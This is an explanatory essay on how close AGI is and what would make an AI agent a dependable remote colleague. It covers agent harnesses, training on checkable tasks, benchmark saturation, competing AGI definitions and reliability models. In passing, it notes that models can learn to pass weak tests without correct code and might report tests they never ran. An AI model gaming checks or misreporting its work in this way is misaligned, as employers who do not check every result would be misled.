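# How close AGI is, and when an AI system counts as a working colleague

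## AI agents, how they are trained and how they are tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Researchers define it in different ways, and informed people forecast its arrival anywhere from 2027 to after 2050. A more practical threshold is the AI colleague, an AI system that an employer could give the whole range of work in a remote job, as they would a competent hire, without having someone check every result. Almost all the evidence on how close AI is to that threshold comes from tests and trials of AI agents, so it helps to know what an agent is, what its training rewards and what a test score can mean.

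### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can answer a question, but it cannot open a file or send an email. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop".

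*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asks for, say, a diagram in a project's documentation, the software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and its permissions, and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that displays the documentation file. The software, rather than the model, runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call.

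Engineers call the software around the model a harness or scaffolding. It controls which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. The same model can perform better with a good harness, so a test result always reflects the model and harness together.

The prompt grows with every step, but each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output combined. Performance suffers even before the window is full. Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as the text in front of them gets longer, though the decline is more gradual in some than in others. Developers therefore try to keep the prompt short. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its decisions and unsolved bugs, then continues from the summary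 and the five files it opened most recently. An agent can also keep notes in a file, or pass parts of the work to sub-agents that report back in a page or two.

These techniques let agents work for many hours, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters only later. The model itself does not change unless the developer retrains it, so after six months of work an agent has a longer file of notes but the same model.

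### Training on checkable tasks

Developers first train a model to predict text in an enormous collection, then refine the result. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's manual, sorts the refinement into three kinds. Imitating worked examples teaches the model the form of a good answer. Preference tuning teaches it which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks that a program can check, for example by running a unit test on the model's code or comparing its answer with a known one.

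For example, the model might make sixteen attempts at a problem, and the checker gives each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group. If four of the sixteen pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt scores 0.75 above it and a failing one 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs like the passing ones more likely and those like the failing ones less likely. This method doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve the problem, but it does require someone to supply problems of the right difficulty, because if all sixteen attempts fail, or all pass, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

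This training method favours work in which a machine can quickly check thousands of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. Software can verify a proof or test a program, but no comparable software exists for checking a hiring decision or a marketing plan. AI companies also have financial reasons to focus on coding. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that programmers are expensive, which makes coding models easy to sell, and that the companies badly want to automate their own research. Coding is therefore ahead of other skills partly because companies put more effort into it and partly because the method suits it. People disagree about whether the skill carries over to work that no program can check.

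Even in coding, the check covers only part of what an employer wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards usually measure a narrow kind of quality, and a model can also learn to write code that passes weak tests without being correct. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied this gap on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its *Research Update* (2025) reports that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of thin test coverage, poor formatting or general untidiness. Those agents are now long out of date, but code that passes a test may still not be usable.

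### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. A score of 70% means little without the human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tasks.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This sample suits a question about human abilities in general, but an employer choosing between an agent and an accountant would want a comparison with accountants.

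Good human baselines are also scarce and usually include few people. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task under conditions close to the agent's, with a soft limit of four hours. The agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. Both people could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agent used, so the baseline is a person with an AI assistant, which is how many people now work, rather than a person alone.

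Benchmarks become less useful as the best models' scores converge. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the test seems to allow. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They then converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores get closer together. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or above, which counts as high or very high saturation.

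That count of "nearly half" depends heavily on one choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, the team treated a test of n questions as though it had only √n. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.86 (high) with √n but 0.05 (low) with all 400 questions counted. When the team checked the effect of counting every question, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same band, but the ranking from least to most saturated stayed similar. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the "nearly half" figure.

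When a test no longer separates the best models, they may have mastered the skill, or the test may be too small or too flawed to show the differences that remain. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions. Once a model solves the hardest tasks in a set, its score gives only a lower limit on its ability. METR has had this problem with its own tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an expanded set as "nearly saturated".

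Test makers have responded by hiding questions and changing what they score. In October 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its main index on private questions or hidden answers. Secrecy may not delay saturation much. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though their sample included only four private ones, too few to settle the question. The index also includes FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 tasks from real open-source projects. Solutions are scored on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, which is much closer to the standard that METR's early agents failed.

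### Clean and messy tasks

In February 2026 a staff member at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to hand over three parts of their job to AI agents. Two of these tasks, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), illustrate a distinction that much of the later evidence depends on.

One task was to rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code had access to the research paper, the existing page, descriptions of the required graphs and the permitted range of every parameter. The task was fully specified and self-contained, and anyone could quickly check the result by comparing its curves with those of the published version.

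The other task was to write a publishable article about a survey of AI forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the survey questions, the results and earlier articles as style examples. There is no rule for when such an article is good enough, and the writer had never written down much of what they wanted. That makes the task messy, which means it has unclear goals, scattered context, other people involved, or results that show only later.

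Both attempts failed. The web page worked but gave wrong predictions. After about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that the writer preferred to start from scratch. Several generations of models have come out since, so the failures now matter less than the writer's forecasts. The writer found the article easier than the web page, yet expected AI to manage it about a year later.

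Many jobs are messier than either example. Wiblin describes a chief executive who must work out what deserves attention, and whose choices take months or years to show their effects, if anyone can ever tell whether they were right. Benchmarks seldom cover work like this because researchers need to run them quickly, often and automatically. As a result, systems do better in tests than in practical use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, calls the "evaluation gap". *Benchmarking real work* suggests one way to narrow it, which is to set a large goal, such as an ambitious research question, that requires setting priorities and managing resources along the way. Such tests have a fairly clear goal and a messy route to it, but they are expensive.

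### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and a proper one spreads probability over many years. For example, a forecaster might give a 25% chance that an AI colleague will exist by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2033 and 75% by the end of 2045.

The middle figure is the median, which means this forecaster thinks an AI colleague is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2033. Newspapers tend to print only this figure, as in "AI colleagues by 2033". Half of the probability falls between the end of 2029 and the end of 2045, and a quarter falls after that, which includes the possibility of never. The spread is uneven, with about 6% in each of the four years up to the median and about 2% in each of the twelve years after it. A forecaster with the same median but outer years of 2031 and 2036 would hold a very different view.

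A forecaster's median date can move later just because time passes, without any news about AI. Suppose 2029 ends, no AI colleague has appeared and the forecaster has learned nothing else. That rules out the first quarter of the probability, so the new median is the date that was previously at 62.5%. If the probability between 2033 and 2045 is spread evenly, that date is the end of 2039, six years later than the old median.

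The forecast dates also refer to different milestones. The median dates in Epoch AI's article run from late 2027 to early 2029, but they are for single tasks. The writer expected to keep the job for some years after that, because new bottlenecks would appear as old ones were resolved. Wiblin calls 2028 plausible for fully automated AI research, which is a different milestone from AGI or an AI that can manage a café.

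### The leading systems in December 2026

The strongest agents now run on models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families from OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 tops the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By July, according to Wiblin, the best systems often completed well-specified software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and Claude wrote 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own products and tools. AI has also settled well-known open problems in mathematics, including a conjecture on unit distances that an OpenAI model disproved in May. Measurement has not kept up with this progress. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".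 People still decide what is worth doing, supply unwritten context, and catch the occasional bad decision before it costs money. A San Francisco shop with an AI manager got through its daily business tolerably well, but the manager almost entirely neglected long-term strategy.

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) uses the word "colleague" for agents with a lasting workspace of files and tools and a stock of reusable procedures. This definition describes how developers build a system, and an agent could meet it and still need a person to check everything it produces. The paper also calls for tests that check whether the work reached its intended end state instead of scoring an answer. We still need to know which observations would show that a system is a colleague and not a tool.

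## Proposed definitions of AGI and of an AI colleague

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001. Researchers, companies and investors have since defined AGI by the jobs a system could do, its economic value or its mental abilities. Their thresholds differ so much that people who agree on what a system does can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

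### Tests based on jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Nilsson's test would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that AI programs could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal. Nilsson's sample of jobs, which also appears in Nilsson's lecture slides, came from an American job listing and included financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected other researchers to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and replied that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too.

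Nilsson later relaxed the test, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Machines only had to be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone used them to do so. MIRI suggests giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It admits that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. Exams can also be too lenient for a machine. They test what distinguishes a qualified person from an unqualified one, not what nearly all people can do, such as remembering last week's instructions, so an AI system could pass without those basic abilities.

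Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, described something much closer to an AI colleague, the "drop-in remote worker". This is an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, exchanges messages with the team, uses the company's software and can go away for weeks to finish a big project on its own. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that GPT-4 already had the raw ability to do a good part of many people's jobs but lacked three things:

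- Context. GPT-4 was like a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, who has not read the company's documents or spoken to anyone on the team.
- Sustained work. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week. A few hundred tokens then correspond to a few minutes of thought, and millions to several months. GPT-4 could make coherent use of only hundreds.
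- Use of a computer, which includes joining video calls, sending email and working in shared documents.

Agents now use computers and work for many hours at a time, so two of these gaps have narrowed a great deal. Aschenbrenner also expected companies to need to rebuild their workflows to use weaker systems, but not to use a drop-in worker. If he is right, much of the economic effect could arrive suddenly.

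Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The judge does not reveal the work in advance, so developers cannot tune their models to it as they can with a published benchmark.

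Ng's test is the only one of these proposals in which the system learns a job and then does it. But Ng doesn't say in how many different jobs a system must succeed, and an employer could learn little about a system's bookkeeping from its success in a call centre. The test's few days are also too short to judge decisions whose results show only months later.

### Economic thresholds

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not state whether "most" refers to tasks, working hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, a system confined to a computer is unlikely to qualify. OpenAI kept AGI in its mission statement when it published *Our principles* in 2026, but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company now puts less weight on AGI and more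 on present-day questions of power.

Other economic definitions measure effects, such as the two that METR's *AGI* lists, $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in world GDP. Profit is a poor test of whether an AI colleague exists, because a company could earn $100 billion from a popular tool that people supervise closely. METR's own definition is AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months.

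The most exact wording comes from a survey of experts and superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its AGI is a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the occupation.
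- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This threshold is in some ways far higher than the one for an AI colleague. A system that beat 90% of professionals in every office job except one, where it beat only 80%, would fail, although most employers would be delighted with it. In other ways the threshold is lower. A system could meet it and still be unable to do five of a paralegal's fifty regular tasks, which somebody else would then have to do. It could also cost $200 an hour when the paralegal costs $40, and few law firms would pay that.

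The survey question also requires that more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the same report describes the threshold more loosely, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who quotes a date from the survey therefore needs to include the criteria.

### Levels and profiles of ability

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind set out the "Levels of AGI" framework in *Position*. They argue that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has deployed it. They object to OpenAI's wording partly because a system might be able to do valuable work that law or custom prevents it from doing. Economic value may also miss abilities such as emotional intelligence.

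Morris and colleagues' framework rates how well a system performs and whether it is narrow or general. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "exceptional" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues consider competent AGI the best match for many earlier definitions, and their 2025 revision still lists it as "not yet achieved".

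They also require metacognitive abilities, which concern a system's grasp of its own thinking, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. They do not list the tasks or set a pass mark, though they say it will probably be very high but below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose work *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, objected that the framework treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling disputes about AGI, points out that the framework has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. A company could therefore help decide whether its own product qualifies.

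The framework has a separate scale for autonomy, from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (fully autonomous AI). AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks at level 1, a consultant at level 2, and an equal collaborator at level 3. At level 4, the AI leads and a person gives guidance and feedback. An employee with a manager is closest to level 4. Morris and colleagues think that level will probably require expert AGI, which performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. That seems too strict for an ordinary job, since many skilled adults below the 50th percentile work without close supervision.

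*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% signifies AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests.

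| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

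The total score more than doubled in two years, but the score for long-term storage, the ability that matters most for an employee, did not change. Tests of this ability include recalling a story after a delay and applying a correction consistently without a reminder. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities and none on this one would score 90%, but an employer would have to correct the same mistake every week. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, so the 57% does not measure current systems.

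The scores also aren't meant to predict automation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and exclude specialised professional know-how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper with its own list of ten faculties, warns that tests of mental ability cannot replace trials of the work a system will do. Its list does include social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately, which many office jobs need.

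### An AI population that survives without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies whether AI could take over the world, tries to avoid the term AGI because people can easily weaken its meaning. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. If every human suddenly died, such a population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely with the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had. The AI systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make chips, put up buildings and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out.

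Cotra thought this might happen within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Unlike the DeepMind framework, this milestone depends on deployment, since people might still run power plants even if AI systems could. Cotra regards that as an advantage, and expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production as soon as they can. People can use phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" while expecting different things, but a forecast of this milestone would show that someone who expects slow adoption disagrees with Cotra about the future.

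The milestone is of little use for predicting when an AI colleague will arrive, because a system could do an accountant's whole job decades before robots can build a chip factory.

### Whether AGI is already here

Sequoia Capital's *2026* (2026), an essay by investors at the venture capital firm, says AGI has arrived. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which takes knowledge, reasoning and the ability to try again after a mistake. In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, but it can't tell from them who is good, so it looks at recorded conference talks. It then checks the speakers' social media accounts, picks three candidates, rules out two and drafts an email to the third, all in 31 minutes.

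In the example, an agent changes its approach without instructions, which is part of what employers pay for. But the investors don't mention in their essay whether the candidate was any good or whether the founder had to redo the search. They call their definition functional rather than technical. They accepted that agents still made up facts and sometimes confidently took the wrong approach, and estimated that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a definition that agents could meet at that stage sets a standard far below that of a colleague.

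The policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra, who reports the claim in Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because the model couldn't do some useful things that people can, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Cotra thought better scaffolding alone would not fix this, because agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory.

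Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reached the same conclusion a little later, after comparing Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 models with four prominent definitions, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's definition requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all the cognitive things humans do. Todd found the models superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks of several hours, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days. They also struggled to handle people trying to cheat them and to judge how confident they should be. Todd thinks the human level matters because a system below it remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce.

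Lists of what AI systems fail at go out of date quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark built on unfamiliar games, the best models scored about 1% before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the organisers' harness. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, gave these figures in September 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition.

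Forrester wrote down its definition of AGI in August 2025, before assessing Astra, which protects it from the charge of lowering the bar to fit the model. It defined AGI as software that acts autonomously toward goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It then divided AGI into four stages. At the first, "competent AGI", a system works within one domain under close supervision, and Forrester judges that Astra has only just reached this stage. But close supervision in one domain is hard to reconcile with acting autonomously across domains, so the first stage does not meet Forrester's own general definition. This looks like a case of the "downward-defining AGI" that Aschenbrenner complained about in 2024.

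Forrester and the sceptics disagree much less about the facts. Forrester reports that Astra's learning "dies with the run", and that today's models don't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared context the way a colleague does. Todd and Cotra had named similar weaknesses in earlier models. The table below applies five definitions to Astra, based mostly on Forrester's findings.

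| Definition | Threshold | Does GPT-6 Astra pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital | Can figure things out | Yes. It wrote its own code libraries in the middle of unfamiliar games in order to solve them. |
| Forrester, first stage | Useful in one domain under close supervision | Yes, narrowly, by Forrester's own scoring. |
| Morris and colleagues, competent AGI | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Unclear. It learned new games, but the learning did not last, and the framework has no task list or pass mark. |
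| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Almost certainly not. Long-term storage alone is worth 10%. |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | No. One failed occupation is enough, and some consist largely of negotiation. |

Astra clearly meets only the two definitions that allow human supervision. An employer who dismissed Astra's supervisor after hearing that AGI had arrived would be relying on a definition that Astra has not met.

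### What an AI colleague would need

An AI colleague can be narrower than AGI, since it has to do only one remote job rather than all of them. But it has to do the whole job, and the definitions and the arguments about them suggest eight requirements: breadth, reliability, independence, use of context, learning on the job, knowing when to ask, honest reporting and acceptable cost.

Breadth here means the full range of work the job involves. A bookkeeping agent needs to reconcile accounts, chase a missing invoice and explain the result to a manager on a call, but it doesn't need to write poetry. Reliability is separate from breadth. Some researchers argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

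Independence means deciding what to do next over weeks or months without a person dividing the work into pieces. If an agent can do every piece correctly but can't decide what to do next, its manager still has to make those decisions, which are the hardest part of the job.

Context is what a new hire picks up in the first month. An agent can read some of it in documents within minutes. The rest is not written down, and a software engineer who blogs as ezyang (2026) points out that a model may have to talk to people to get it. People and AI systems can gain the experience of releasing a feature to customers only by releasing it, so an AI system that reads a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for the release, however long it takes.

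Learning on the job means lasting improvement from that experience. An agent can know from context that a certain client hates phone calls, but learning also makes it better at handling difficult clients in general, including new ones. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term storage and Astra's forgetting after each run both concern this requirement. Notes in a file satisfy it only in part.

An agent that asks its manager about everything saves them little time, but if it never asks, it will sometimes guess wrong on something important. To know when to ask, it must be able to predict how well it will do a task and judge afterwards how well it did. Morris and colleagues treat this ability as a prerequisite for generality.

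Honest reporting matters because an employer who does not check every result relies on the agent's own account of what it finished, skipped or got wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a model invents facts, but a model can recall facts accurately and still report that it ran a test it never ran. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* comes closest to covering honest reporting when it discusses propensities, its term for what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. It calls propensities critical to deployment decisions but leaves them out of its list of faculties.

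Todd suggests that an agent should cost no more than a skilled human, which is a stricter limit than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The employer also pays for the time people spend supervising and correcting the agent. If a person costs $60 an hour and an agent does an hour's work for $10, the saving disappears once someone on the same pay spends 50 minutes checking the work.

The next table shows which requirements each definition states outright. Some definitions imply others. For example, a system that could not follow a company's habits would hardly do a job "acceptably" in Nilsson's sense. But someone turning a definition into a test can easily leave out a requirement that is only implied.

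| Definition | Breadth | Reliability | Independence | Context | Learning | Asking | Honesty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Aschenbrenner | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ng | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| OpenAI | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| METR | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
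| Forecasting Research Institute | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Morris and colleagues | yes | no | separate scale | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Cotra | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sequoia Capital | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Forrester, first stage | no | no | no | no | one session | partly | no | no |

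No row includes honest reporting or reliability. Marcus has proposed a definition that mentions reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", but it gives no figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's 90% is the share of an occupation's tasks at which the system beats the professional, not a measure of reliability. A system could meet it while failing at one of those tasks one time in ten, if professionals fail more often, or one time in ten thousand. An employer would treat those two failure rates very differently.

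## How reliable a colleague has to be

If every step of a job has to succeed and the steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of finishing a hundred-step job (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. To finish 99 out of 100 such jobs, the agent can make only about one error in 10,000 steps. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a single request, so a small difference in its error rate can determine whether the employer gets a usable result.

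### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count, because one agent may do in a single step what another does in five. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) instead uses METR's measure of a task's length, which is the time a skilled person needs to do it. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those human minutes, however far it has got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, h. The chance of finishing a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/h), and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

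The half-life model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time. Setting (1/2)^(t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. (As a check, an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches gives a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing all three.) For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with the model's prediction of about three times. These errors don't look like noise because they all fall on the same side.

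The gap matters more at the success rates employers care about. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added a second parameter, k, to the model. The chance of success becomes (1/2)^((t/h)^k), where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. A k of 1 gives the original model, and a k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

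With k at 0.6, the same agent succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 50 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and Ord called such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

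The failure rate may only seem to fall during a task because the data mix easier and harder tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its overall success rate drops by 29% over the first hour of task length but by only 9% between the eighth hour and the ninth, because by then nearly all its successes are on the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fit can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task carry more information, and for five leading models in METR's older data they point towards a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and the whole analysis rests on assumptions that the data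 cannot confirm. These curves are therefore little help to a manager deciding whether to check on a long job early or late.

### Recovery from mistakes

Competent people make errors all day and fix most of them, whereas the hundred-step calculation assumes that one error ruins the job. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%. Recovery also makes the steps depend on one another, since a test run at step 40 can let the agent fix a mistake from step 12. This dependence can also hurt the agent. If it misreads the client's request at step 3, it may carry out the next 97 steps perfectly on the wrong task.

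Ord saw a possible sign of better recovery from mistakes in METR's results for people. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. But Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern. Agents have improved at recovering. METR compared failed runs in a 2025 paper and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an older GPT-4 model tended to repeat failed actions. Wiblin attributes the sudden popularity of coding agents in late 2025 to a lower chance of error at each step, which made delegating a well-specified task faster than doing it yourself.

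Some mistakes can't be fixed by the time anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The agent could have redone any of the other 96 without anyone knowing, but it could not take back the message.

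### Why retrying helps with only some tasks

If an agent has a 50% chance on every task, four attempts at a task will produce at least one success 94% of the time. In practice, an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks. METR looked at how an agent based on GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Wiblin, METR uses these thirds as a rule of thumb for tasks near any model's 50% horizon.

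If a system always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest, four attempts per task raise its success rate from 50% to 65%. More attempts can't raise it above 67%. Retrying also requires a way to recognise a success, and if no program can check the work, someone has to read all four attempts.

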